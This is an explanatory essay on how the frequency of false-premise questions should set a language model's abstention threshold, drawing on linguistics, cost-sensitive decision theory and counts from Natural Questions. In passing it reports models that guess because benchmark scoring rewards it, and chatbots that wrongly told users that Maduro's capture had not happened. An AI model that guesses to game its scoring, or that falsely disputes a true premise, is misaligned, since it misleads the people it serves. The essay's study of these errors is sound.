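# How the real frequency of false-premise questions should set a model's abstention threshold

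## What a false-premise question is and how a model can respond

A false-premise question rests on something untrue. One example is "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" Curie co-discovered polonium and radium, but Martin Heinrich Klaproth discovered uranium in 1789, before she was born. People ask such questions in good faith, especially about subjects they know little about. A language model can answer the question as asked or dispute its premise, and how readily it should dispute the premise depends a good deal on how common such questions are among all those it receives.

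*Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) reports that in January 2021 the search engine Bing answered the Curie question with "1896". The date may have come from Henri Becquerel's discovery of radioactivity that year, which he made using a uranium salt. In reply to this question, "1896" is short for "Marie Curie discovered uranium in 1896", which can be true only if she discovered uranium. Any other year would be wrong for the same reason, even 1789, when uranium was discovered. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) makes the general point that any direct answer, taken together with its question, entails whatever the question presupposes. A more careful search for the date does not help, because the question wrongly assumes that Curie made the discovery.

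### Presuppositions and their triggers

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes a standard test, which is to negate a sentence or turn it into a question and see which of its implications remain. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" implies that China used to stockpile them. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" still imply this, but neither implies that the stockpiling has ended.

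Linguists call the words and constructions that carry presuppositions "triggers". Kim and colleagues chose six kinds by their frequency in Natural Questions, a collection of real questions typed into Google. The first is question words. "Who did Jane talk to?" presupposes that Jane talked to someone. The second is the word "the", which on the usual account presupposes that the thing exists and that the context picks out only one. The third is verbs such as "discover", "find out" and "prove", which presuppose that the clause after them is true, so "When was it discovered that the sun rotates?" presupposes that the sun rotates. The other three are possessives ("Fred's sister"), time clauses ("when the murderer escaped") and counterfactual conditionals. In the Curie question, the false presupposition comes from "when", because asking when an event happened presupposes that it did. It doesn't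 come from "discover", whose object there is a noun and which adds at most that there was uranium to find. Of 30 unanswerable questions that Kim and colleagues attributed to a failed presupposition, 19 involved question words, 10 involved "the" and one involved a verb like "discover".

Some presuppositions have no trigger. For *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked how martial artists punch cement blocks without breaking their hands. The most popular reply was that the blocks are not very strong and the performers hit them at their weakest points. No single word in the question triggers the assumption that the blocks are strong, and the asker could deny making it, but there would be little reason to ask the question without it.

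Kaplan found something similar in the question "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" "No" is a correct answer even if Sandy never took the exam, so the question does not strictly presuppose that Sandy took it. But nobody who knew that Sandy hadn't taken it would ask. Kaplan called this weaker kind of assumption a presumption, meaning that every direct answer but one entails it. The distinction matters little for a model deciding how to reply, because when either kind of assumption is false, the asker has a mistaken belief that a direct answer would leave uncorrected.

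### Four situations that look alike

Some false-premise questions ask about something that does not exist. Natural Questions contains "what is the stock symbol for mars candy", but Mars has no stock symbol because it is not publicly traded. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports a similar case. Google's AI Overviews, the automated answers at the top of its search results, explained that the made-up saying "You can't lick a badger twice" means you cannot deceive a person a second time.

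Other questions assume something false about a real thing, as with Curie and uranium, or with the forum user who asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. This kind is much more common on the forum that Yu and colleagues studied, where only 3 of 50 sampled false presuppositions were false claims of existence. It is probably also harder to catch. An invented name may stand out because it is unfamiliar, but Marie Curie and uranium are both familiar and appear together in many true sentences.

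A premise may also be impossible to verify from the available source, which does not make it false. Kim and colleagues judged each presupposition against a single Wikipedia page. "Where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel" failed because the page did not indicate that the squirrel was sold anywhere. Yu and colleagues later found that most of the presuppositions in this collection are not false by general knowledge. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from a supplied text, avoids this ambiguity by using texts that contradict the premise, so the premise is false according to the text regardless of outside facts. In one example, a user asks how many Model Z cars were sold, but the text states that the maker never released the Model Z.

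In the remaining case, the question is sound but the model does not know the answer. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, separates reasons for not answering that lie in the query from those that lie in the model's knowledge. The two are easy to confuse because a model has no information about either a thing that never existed or a thing missing from its training data. In January 2026, hours after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that the capture had not happened, and Perplexity replied that credible reporting did not support the premise. Both replies presented a lack of information as an error by the user. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) adds that ChatGPT got the same question right on January 5, when it searched the web.

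Research often merges these situations. *RefusalBench* uses one "false premise" label for the unreleased car, a question about why John stopped attending meetings he had never attended, and a question about the wife of a married bachelor, a contradiction in terms. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) sorts replies more finely, with separate labels for uncertainty, refusal and rejection of an "invalid entity or premise", but the last label still combines non-existence with every other false premise. A score from either work measures how a model handles the mixture and is little guide to how it would handle non-existence questions alone.

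### The possible replies and Kaplan's argument

A model can answer the Curie question as asked ("1896"), or it can challenge the premise by saying that Klaproth, not Curie, discovered uranium. It can also say "I don't know" or ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean radium?" A model abstains when it declines to answer the question as asked, so both challenging the premise and saying "I don't know" count as abstaining.

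Hearing "I don't know" is quite different for the asker from getting a full correction, but many tests do not record the difference. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a large collection of questions, many of them unanswerable. It separated questions with false premises from those with no known answer and those that lack a needed detail. But its automatic judge recorded only whether the model had abstained, so "I don't know" earned the same credit as a full correction.

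Kaplan explains why the difference matters. In a cooperative conversation, a person who asks a question leaves the respondent a choice of answers, so someone who believed the question's presupposition was false would have no reason to ask it. The respondent can therefore infer that the asker accepts the presupposition, and if the respondent doesn't challenge it, the asker will take the silence as agreement. Kaplan concludes that a respondent who detects the mistake must correct it, even when a correct direct answer is available. For example, if a customer asks which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners, a shop assistant who knows that no department sells knives should say so. Answering "None" would be accurate but would leave the customer thinking that knives are for sale.

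Kaplan called the habit of giving accurate but unhelpful replies "stonewalling". In his example, a user asks a university database which students got an F in a certain course in spring 1977 and receives an empty list. The user then asks whether anyone failed and is told no, and asks how many passed and is told zero. The user learns that the university did not give the course that term only by asking a fourth question. By the same reasoning, "I don't know" is a poor reply to the Curie question from a model that has the facts, because it avoids inventing a date but leaves the error uncorrected. People do give the kind of corrective reply Kaplan wanted. In *Why Ask?*, Hobbs and Robinson (1979) examined indirect answers in conversations about practical tasks and listed three types: replies that deny a presupposition, replies that answer the question in a roundabout way, and replies that serve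 the asker's wider aims.

The duty to correct a premise applies when the listener knows it to be false. Listeners constantly go along with premises they cannot check, which is reasonable when they have no reason for doubt. If a speaker mentions "Fred's sister" to people who didn't know Fred had one, they simply add her to what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this accommodation and notes that it works best for unremarkable information. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) applies the idea to arithmetic problems with an unsupported premise added, such as "Given that Wendi sells each of them for $3". A model that accepts the price and computes a total has not obviously done anything wrong, since its answer can be read as conditional on that price. The hard cases are premises that a model has some reason to doubt but cannot prove false.

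Kaplan's own program, CO-OP, seldom had to deal with them. It answered questions from a database, and it ran the parts of a query separately only when the whole query returned nothing, to find which part had failed. When asked who sponsored projects in mass storage, it replied, "I don't know of any projects in mass storage." A language model gets no such signal, because it can produce a date for Curie's discovery of uranium as easily as for her discovery of radium. It has to judge the premise itself and will sometimes be wrong.

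### Two errors, and why the base rate matters

A miss occurs when a model answers a false-premise question as though the premise were true, as in the explanation of the badger saying. A false challenge occurs when a model disputes the premise of a sound question, as ChatGPT did over Maduro. A model can be good at avoiding one error and bad at avoiding the other. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, found that the model made up answers to 69.1% of 110 false-premise questions but needlessly refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable ones.

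Suppose a checking step scores each question by how likely its premise is to be false. The threshold is the score at which the model abstains, which here means challenging the premise instead of answering. With a lower threshold, the model catches more false premises but also disputes more true ones. The base rate is the share of questions in a given setting that have a false premise.

In a made-up example, a checker reviews 1,000 questions. At a low threshold, it catches 90% of false-premise questions and wrongly challenges 20% of sound ones. At a high threshold, it catches 60% of false-premise questions and wrongly challenges 2% of sound ones.

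| False-premise questions in 1,000 | Policy | Misses | False challenges | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Never challenge | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 500 | High threshold | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| 500 | Low threshold | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | Never challenge | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 | High threshold | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 50 | Low threshold | 5 | 190 | 195 |

On a test where half the questions have a false premise, the low threshold is clearly best. When only 50 in 1,000 do, it produces almost four times as many errors as having no checker, and about four in five of its challenges dispute something true. The checker is just as accurate on each type of question, but there are many more sound questions for it to get wrong. These totals treat the two errors as equally bad, which they may not be. At the lower base rate, the low threshold prevents 45 misses but adds 190 false challenges, so it beats never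 challenging only if a miss does more than about four times the harm of a false challenge.

Real checkers show the same pattern. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, scored replies to questions with and without false premises. They weighted the scores by a realistic base rate of false-premise questions, which they estimated at about 13% from a sample of 100 chatbot questions. The model scored best when simply asked to answer and worst when asked to look for a false premise first. They traced the loss to the fact-checking step, which tended to treat premises it could not verify as false. On questions about cancer, without any outside text, Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones.

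Checking presuppositions one at a time increases the risk of wrongly challenging a sound question, because most questions have more than one. Kim and colleagues found 134 valid presuppositions in 53 questions chosen to cover all the presupposition triggers in their study. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true presuppositions, and its errors are independent, a sound question with three presuppositions has about a 14% chance of being wrongly challenged.

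## The decision rule: how frequency and costs fix a threshold

Whether a model should challenge a question depends on how likely the premise is to be false and on how much worse one error is than the other. Let p be the probability that the premise is false, c_miss the cost of a miss and c_false the cost of a false challenge. Suppose for now that the model can only answer as asked or challenge. Answering does harm only if the premise is false, so its expected cost is p × c_miss. Challenging does harm only if the premise is true, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_false. The model should challenge when answering has the higher expected cost:

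p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_false

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally costly, 0.2 if a miss costs four times as much as a false challenge, and 0.75 if a false challenge costs three times as much as a miss. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold unchanged.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this threshold for any choice between two actions and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore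 refuse a $20 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 34%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. A model's threshold can vary between questions in the same way, since a false premise about a drug dose can do more damage than one about a film.

Each cost in the formula is the difference in value between the wrong reply and the right one. Suppose that, relative to the asker's position before the reply, a correct answer or a justified correction is worth +1, a false challenge −1 and a miss −3. A false challenge then costs 2, because the asker ends up at −1 instead of +1, and a miss costs 4, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 4), or about 0.33. Counting only the harms, 1 and 3, would lower the threshold to 0.25 and lead to too many challenges. Elkan found entries with different baselines in the cost table of a published loan dataset, and recommends measuring every outcome as a gain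 or loss from the position before the decision.

### How much evidence a challenge needs

Before a model has any evidence about a particular question, its best estimate of p is the base rate, π. *Hypothesis Testing* (Oppenheim and Verghese, 2010) shows that, without evidence, always choosing the more common possibility makes the fewest errors. If both kinds of error have equal costs, a model that cannot tell false-premise questions from others should therefore never challenge a premise when the base rate is below 50%.

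Evidence changes the estimate through the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is for a false-premise question than for a sound one. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the premise is false divided by the probability that it is true. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio:

p / (1 − p) = π / (1 − π) × likelihood ratio

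In odds, the cost rule is to challenge when p / (1 − p) exceeds c_false / c_miss. Putting the two together, the model should challenge when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (c_false / c_miss)

| Base rate | Ratio needed, equal costs | Ratio needed, miss 4 times as costly | Ratio needed, miss 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| 13% | 6.7 | 1.7 | 0.67 |
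| 1.5% | 66 | 16 | 6.6 |

If both kinds of error are equally serious, the evidence needed to justify a challenge is almost seven times stronger when 13% of questions have false premises than when half do, and 66 times stronger when 1.5% do. Where the likelihood ratio required for a challenge is below 1, the model should challenge by default and answer only if the evidence favours the premise. Gutierrez-Osuna, in *Introduction to Pattern Recognition*, notes that no rule has a lower probability of error than a likelihood-ratio test, but that the test must be adjusted further when one error is worse than the other, as when mistaking a cancer patient for a healthy person is much more serious than the reverse.

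The same formula determines how low to set a checker's threshold. Moving the made-up checker from its high threshold to its low one challenges another 30% of the false-premise questions and another 18% of the sound ones, so the extra challenges have a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. If a miss and a false challenge are equally bad, that is enough at a base rate of 50%, where the required ratio is 1, but not at 5%, where it is 19. At 5%, the low threshold would be the better choice only if a miss were more than 11 times as bad as a false challenge. The lower factor of about four applies only when the alternative is having no checker.

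A real model's rejection can be even weaker evidence of a false premise. On Wang and colleagues' cancer questions, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of false presuppositions but also failed to accept 67% of true ones. If all those failures count as rejections, a rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. It would raise the probability of a false premise from a base rate of 13% to only about 17%.

### Counting the base rate only once

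The rule for p is equivalent to the rule for the likelihood ratio, even though only the latter contains the base rate, because p already includes the base rate if it is calibrated to the deployment. Calibrated means that 60% of the questions in that deployment to which the model gives a probability of 0.6 have a false premise. At equal costs, the model should challenge all of those questions, whether false premises make up 13% of its questions or 1.5%. When the base rate is lower, fewer questions get a probability as high as 0.6, and the average of p over all questions equals the base rate.

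When p is calibrated to the deployment, only costs should move the threshold. A developer who raises the threshold because false premises are rare is counting the base rate twice. At a base rate of 13%, for example, the developer might move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.87. The model would then answer a question whose premise has an 80% chance of being false, which makes sense only if a false challenge costs more than four times as much as a miss.

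The cut-off for a raw score has to rise as the base rate falls. If a checker rates questions from 1 to 10 for how doubtful they look, a rating of 8 doesn't correspond to a fixed probability, because the share of false premises among questions rated 8 falls with the base rate. The same is true of a probability calibrated on a different mix of questions. If developers calibrated it on a test where half the questions had false premises, the right cut-off at equal costs is 1 − π, which is 0.75 at a base rate of 25%, 0.87 at 13% and 0.985 at 1.5%. Using 1 − π for a probability already calibrated to the deployment would count the base rate twice.

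Some methods rank examples well but give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. For these methods, Elkan advises finding the threshold by testing different values on real data. For false premises, this means labelling a sample of questions from the deployment and choosing the threshold with the lowest total cost.

The mix of questions used in training also affects the threshold. Suppose developers collect 1,000 questions, 13% of which have false premises, and keep only 130 of the 870 sound ones so that the two kinds are equally common. By Elkan's formula for rebalanced training sets, a classifier that learns from this set and challenges at 0.5 behaves like one that learned from the original mix and challenges at 0.13. The developers have in effect treated a miss as 6.7 times as costly as a false challenge, probably without meaning to. Elkan recommends training on the original data and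 applying the costs afterwards, when turning the classifier's probabilities into decisions.

### Correcting a probability from another setting

A probability calibrated on one mix of questions can often be converted for another without retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), start from a medical case in which researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of sick and healthy people and then use it on a population where the disease has a different frequency. Their correction, which they describe as well known, weights each probability by the ratio of the new base rate to the old:

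new p = A / (A + B), where A = (π_new / π_old) × p and B = ((1 − π_new) / (1 − π_old)) × (1 − p)

Suppose a checker calibrated on a half-and-half test gives a question a 0.80 probability of having a false premise, and the base rate in deployment is 13%. Then A is 0.26 × 0.80 = 0.208, B is 1.74 × 0.20 = 0.348, and the corrected probability is about 0.37. Counting questions gives the same result. If the test had 500 questions of each kind and the checker gave this score to 80 false-premise questions and 20 sound ones, it gave the score to 16% of false-premise questions and 4% of sound ones. At those rates, 1,000 deployment questions would include about 21 of the 130 false-premise questions and 35 of the 870 sound ones with this score, so about 21 of 56 would have a false premise.

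If a miss and a false challenge are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, so correcting the probability of a false premise from 0.80 to 0.37 means the model should answer instead of challenging. If a miss is twice as bad as a false challenge, the threshold is 0.33 and the model should still challenge. At a base rate of 1.5%, the corrected probability would be only about 0.06, which is below both thresholds.

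The new base rate is often unknown, because nobody has labelled the deployment's questions. Saerens and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. The older method uses how often the classifier flags questions. If the classifier flags 60% of false-premise questions and 2% of sound ones, and it flags 5% of all questions in the deployment, the base rate must be about 5.2%. Their own method starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects the classifier's probability for each question using that estimate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

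They tested both methods on artificial data, with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When the true base rate of one class was 10%, their method estimated it at 14.7% on average and the older method at 18.1%. The correction still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% they got with the true base rate. An overestimate of this size could matter more for false premises. At equal costs, a checker set for a base rate of 14.7% when the true rate is 10% will challenge at a likelihood ratio of 5.8 instead of 9.

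The correction assumes, as Saerens and colleagues and Elkan both state, that only the proportions of the two classes change between settings. Within each class, the checker's scores must be distributed in the deployment as they were in the test. This will often be untrue. A test built around invented names contains false premises that stand out, whereas Yu and colleagues found that very few false presuppositions on the forum they studied were claims that something exists. Suppose that in the example above only 4% of the deployment's false-premise questions scored 0.80, instead of 16%, because they were subtler. That score would then be equally common for both kinds of question, and the true probability of a false premise would be the base rate of 13%, not the corrected 37%.

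The scores of sound questions can also change. After a surprising event, many true premises look false to a model whose training data ended earlier, as happened with questions about Maduro's capture. If 8% of sound questions, rather than 4%, got a score of 0.80, the true probability of a false premise at that score would be about 23%. Only labelled questions from the deployment would reveal either change, because the formula cannot show it.

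### Thresholds on being correct

Researchers usually set the abstention threshold on the probability that the model's answer is correct, which depends on the premise and on everything else the model might get wrong. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind for a pattern-recognition system, which is to accept the most probable classification if its probability is high enough and otherwise reject the case. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.25 for a rejection, the system should accept only when the chance of error is below 0.25, which means the probability of being correct is above 0.75.

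Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. If raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.76 makes the system reject another 2% of cases, about a quarter of those would have been errors, so the overall error rate falls by about half a percentage point. Both this calculation and the rule itself work only if the probabilities are right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating a threshold of this kind in the prompt. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t) and "I don't know" scores 0. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has an expected score of

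q − (1 − q) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the middle figure as 2.)

They argue that models learn to guess because of how they are usually scored. Most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined scored answers this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered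 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5.

They then tested whether stating the scoring rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models tested; Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent scale, in which abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, because it makes the choice easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when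 it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Stating t does not settle what its value should be. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, but consider this impractical because the ideal penalty differs by problem, application and user group. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold makes grading fair if everyone can see it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but the operator of a deployed system has to choose a value that fits its users, who rarely give one themselves, as Kalai and colleagues note. A separate problem is that models may not follow a stated t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models barely respond to it, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow it.

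False premises enter this rule through q. If the premise is false, an answer to the question as asked counts as wrong. If it is true, the answer is correct with probability a, the model's accuracy on sound questions. So q = (1 − p) × a, and the model should answer when

(1 − p) × a > t

Take a model with 90% accuracy on sound questions, a threshold of 0.75 and no evidence about the premise beyond the base rate. At a base rate of 13%, q is 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.78, so it should answer. At 25%, q is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, so it should abstain. The switch comes at a base rate of 16.7%. More generally, the model can tolerate a probability of a false premise up to 1 − t/a:

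| Accuracy on sound questions | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47% | 21% | 5% |
| 90% | 44% | 17% | none |
| 80% | 38% | 6% | none |

A model with 80% accuracy has little room for false premises at t = 0.75, because ordinary mistakes already account for 20 of the 25 percentage points of permitted error. The formula also shows that a model calibrated on a benchmark where every question is sound can be overconfident in deployment. On that benchmark q equals a, so a model that is rightly 90% confident there will be right only 78% of the time in a deployment where 13% of questions have false premises, unless it can recognise some of them.

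### Choosing between three replies

At a base rate of 25%, the model in the example should not answer, but it should not challenge either, since without further evidence three out of four challenges would dispute something true. It should say "I don't know". To compare all three replies they need a common scale. Keep the scores for answering, 1 if correct and −3 if wrong, which correspond to t = 0.75. Let a justified challenge also score 1, a false challenge −1 and "I don't know" 0. With 90% accuracy on sound questions, the expected scores are:

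- answer: 0.6 − 3.6p
- challenge: 2p − 1
- "I don't know": 0

Answering is best while p is below 0.17, challenging is best once p is above 0.50, and in between the model should say "I don't know". Without that third reply, it would switch from answering to challenging at 0.29. Saying "I don't know" therefore replaces risky answers between 0.17 and 0.29 and risky challenges between 0.29 and 0.50. The middle range is wide here because both kinds of error have high costs. If the costs were 1 for a wrong answer and 0.5 for a false challenge, the middle range would disappear, and the model should switch from answering to challenging at about 0.39.

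"I don't know" can have a value other than zero, depending on what happens after the model says it. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can give up partway through a chain of reasoning, for example on a maths problem. It shows that a model should abstain when the expected value of continuing falls below the value of what follows abstention, such as passing the problem to a human expert or a stronger model. By the same reasoning, "I don't know" is worth more from a library's chatbot that can hand the question to a librarian than from one that leaves the user with nothing.

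It can also be worth less when the premise is false, if Kaplan is right that askers take silence about a premise as agreement. The table shows how each change moves the boundaries in the example.

| Value of "I don't know" | Answer if p is below | Challenge if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in every case | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.3, because someone else can help | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 0 if the premise is true, −0.5 if it is false | 0.19 | 0.40 |

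A benchmark that gives "I don't know" the same credit as a correction cannot be used to set the upper boundary. A single stated t cannot be used either, because it determines only whether to answer.

### What a guaranteed threshold depends on

Some methods use a set of labelled questions to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, the best-known family, typically produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) adapts the idea to a model that gives one answer or abstains. The operator picks a maximum error rate for the answers the model gives, say 10%. For each of several candidate thresholds, the method calculates the error rate on the labelled questions that the model would answer and adds a margin for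 sampling error. It then selects the threshold that lets the model answer most often while keeping this total under 10%. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that the target cannot be met.

With 20 candidate thresholds, 95% confidence and 1,000 answered calibration questions, the simpler of Dong and Shinnou's two formulas adds a margin of about 5.5 percentage points to the observed error rate. The observed rate would therefore have to be 4.5% or lower to guarantee a true rate of at most 10%.

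The proof requires the calibration and future questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. In practice, both must come from the same population, and the model must stay the same. A change in the base rate of false-premise questions breaks this condition. Suppose the calibration set contained only sound questions, and at the chosen threshold the model answers 80% of them and gets 4.5% of those answers wrong. Suppose also that 13% of questions in deployment have false premises, and the model answers 60% of those. Out of 1,000 questions, it would answer 696 sound ones, getting about 31 wrong, and 78 with false premises, all of them misses. The error rate among its answers would be 14%, well above the guaranteed 10%.

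A change in the other direction is less dangerous. If half the calibration questions had false premises and far fewer do in deployment, and nothing else differs, the error rate among answers will be lower than in calibration. The limit holds, but the threshold is stricter than necessary, so the model declines sound questions it could have answered. The guarantee limits errors among the answers given but not needless abstentions, so meeting it doesn't show whether the threshold is too strict. It also treats all errors alike, so a model could meet a 10% limit overall while answering most false-premise questions as though they were sound.

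Moon shows that a threshold calibrated on one set of questions can work badly on another, even without false premises. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each model's estimate that its own answer was right was converted into a calibrated probability, and the model answered only if that probability was above t. When the calibration came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, the models answered 29% of questions at t = 0.75 and scored worse than if they had abstained on everything. When the two sets were swapped, the threshold was too cautious, but at t = 0.5 it still did better than just telling the models that they could abstain.

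## Counts from search-engine questions

Google could calculate the base rate of false-premise questions in search from its own logs, but its public statement on the subject doesn't give one. In August 2022, Google announced changes to its featured snippets, the boxes that display an answer above the search results. When someone typed "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln", the box had highlighted the date of Lincoln's assassination, which *'Data Void'* (Hern, 2022) reports as "1865". Google described such false premises as "not very common" and said it now showed 40% fewer featured snippets for them. The 40% doesn't measure how often people ask these questions.

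No search company appears to have published a count from its full logs since then. In May 2026, *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) still called it only "conceivable" that many queries to AI models contain inaccurate assumptions. The published estimates come from samples, and the best known use the same dataset, Natural Questions. Between about 1.5% and 11% of its questions have a false or unverified premise, depending on who counted and how. If challenging a true premise is as bad as accepting a false one, a model needs evidence about eight times as strong to justify a challenge when the rate is 1.5% as when it is 11%.

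### How Google built Natural Questions

Natural Questions, which Google researchers released in 2019, contains anonymised English queries from the company's search engine, but it is not a random sample. The researchers kept queries of at least eight words that several people had typed within a short period. They used rules to pick out those that looked like questions and required a Wikipedia page among the top five search results. Annotators then marked a paragraph on that page containing the answer and, where possible, a shorter answer within it, or recorded that the page had no answer.

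This filtering probably changes the base rate, but it is hard to say by how much. A question based on one person's misunderstanding is unlikely to pass a rule that several people must have asked it, and a question about an invented product may not bring up a Wikipedia page at all. But a query of eight words or more has room for more presuppositions than a shorter one. Yu and colleagues report that under 5% of Natural Questions have a false presupposition, and they think heavy filtering is the likely reason the share is so low. They give the figure in a footnote without a sample size, so it is more useful as a check on other counts than as an estimate.

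The annotators found no answer for about half the questions. Researchers call these questions unanswerable, but the label describes a question paired with one page. The answer may be on another page, or the annotator may have missed it, which is easy to do when the supplied text averages 131 paragraphs.

### Two counts from the same dataset

Kim and colleagues randomly drew 100 unanswerable questions from the dataset's development set, a portion that researchers use for testing. Each question contained a word such as "who", "what" or "when", and all five annotators had found no answer to it. Two of the researchers agreed that, for 30 of the 100, an unverified presupposition could explain why the page had no answer. Questions of this form make up about 69% of the development set, so the researchers estimated the share among all unanswerable questions at 0.69 × 30%, or about 21%. They report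 that 51% of the dataset's questions are unanswerable, so the share among all questions is about 11%.

Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, sorted 450 unanswerable questions from the same development set into six categories by why they had no answer. They again used only questions for which the annotators had unanimously found no answer. Fourteen of the 450, or 3%, had a false premise. One was "what harry potter movie came out in 2008"; no Harry Potter film came out that year because the sixth film's release had moved to 2009. Since about half of all the questions are unanswerable, 3% of those is about 1.5% of the total.

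| Count | Questions examined | What counts | Share of those examined | Rough share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 100 unanswerable "wh" questions | The linked page does not support a presupposition | 30% (22% to 40%) | 11% (8% to 14%) |
| Asai and Choi | 450 unanswerable questions | The premise is false after a web search | 3% (2% to 5%) | 1.5% (1% to 3%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Not stated | A presupposition is false by general knowledge | Not stated | Under 5% |

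The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance variation in sampling. They do not overlap, so small samples cannot explain the gap between 11% and 1.5%.

The last column is rough for two other reasons. Both calculations assume that a question with an answer on its page never has a false premise, and both use the share of unanswerable questions in the whole dataset or its training portion. Asai and Choi's results imply that the share in the development set is only about 41%, which would lower the two estimates to about 8.5% and 1.3%.

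Kim and colleagues' adjustment from 30% to 21% could err in the other direction. It assumes that queries without a question word contain no failed presuppositions, but the word "the" triggered 10 of the 30 failures they found, and it also appears in queries without a question word. If those queries failed as often as the ones in the sample, the share of all questions would be about 15%. None of these adjustments brings the two counts close together.

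### Unverified premises and false ones

Most of the gap comes from what each team counted. Kim and colleagues relied on the linked page alone, so they worded their replies to these questions cautiously, with phrases such as "we could not verify that..." Asai and Choi searched the web for an answer before deciding why a question had none.

The question "when is this is us season 2 released on dvd" illustrates the difference. It presupposes that the second season of the television series came out on DVD. The annotators found no answer on that season's Wikipedia page, so Kim and colleagues' method would probably count the presupposition as unverified. Asai and Choi found the release date, September 11, 2018, and classified the question as a retrieval miss, meaning the dataset had paired a good question with the wrong source.

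Retrieval misses of all kinds made up 51% of their sample. About half of these were simple factual questions, and for three quarters of those they found the answer outside Wikipedia. Another 38% of the questions were too vague, ambiguous or subjective to have a single answer, such as "where is turkey commodity largely produced in our country". Each question went into only one category, so a vague question that also had a false premise may not be among the 14, and the 3% could be slightly too low.

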